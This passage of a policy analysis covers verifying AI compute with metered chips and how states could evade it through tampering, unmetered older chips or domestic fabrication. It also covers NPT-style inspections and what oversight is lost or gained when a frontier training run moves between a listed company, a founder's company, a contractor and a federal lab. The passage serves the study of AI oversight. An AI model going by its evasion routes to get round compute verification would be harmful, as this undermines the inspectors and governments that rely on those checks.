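Cheating would also be easier for a state than for a company. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the chips might have to withstand tampering by governments, which could work on them for years in guarded buildings. A government could also use older chips without meters, or make its own. Inspectors would therefore need to watch chip factories as well as data centres. That is feasible while a few companies dominate production, but it would become harder if China built its own complete supply chain.

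If nuclear inspections are a guide, states would accept checks on civilian work first. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. A similar bargain for AI would cover the listed company's run and perhaps the founder's, but not the two military ones. O'Gara and colleagues expected government bodies to care more about safety than companies do, because governments face less commercial pressure. That advantage would not help if the government owned the chips, so a foreign or international body would need to do the checks.

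### What each new owner loses, keeps and gains

Moving the run from the listed company to the founder's company would end regular disclosure to shareholders and, if the founder's company had no sales, most of the duties in the state laws. The EU's rules would not apply until the company released a model in Europe. Victims could still sue, and the government could still restrict exports and chips. The only new requirement would be modest. If the company or its affiliates earned more than $500 million a year, New York and Illinois would require it to name everyone who owned 5% or more, whereas New York requires a listed company to name only its majority owners.

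If the run moved to the contractor, European oversight would disappear, and *Boyle* and the state secrets privilege would make it much harder for victims to sue. The contractor would keep its duties under state law for anything it could lawfully discuss. It would also gain a powerful customer, public auditors and a budget that Congress could cut. These pressures could improve safety if the Pentagon wanted a reliable model more than an early one. A contractor with other customers could also refuse a dangerous order and stay in business, as Anthropic did.

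The federal laboratory would lose the most existing checks. It would have no shareholders, lenders or insurers, neither the EU nor any US state could regulate its military work, and victims could seldom sue it. It would instead be subject to direct government command, an annual budget vote and public auditors, and the government could make binding promises to other countries. The same government that wants the model would hold most of these new controls, although Congress and the GAO are separate from the president and could use theirs against his wishes. Treaty inspectors would be the main exception because they would not answer to that government.
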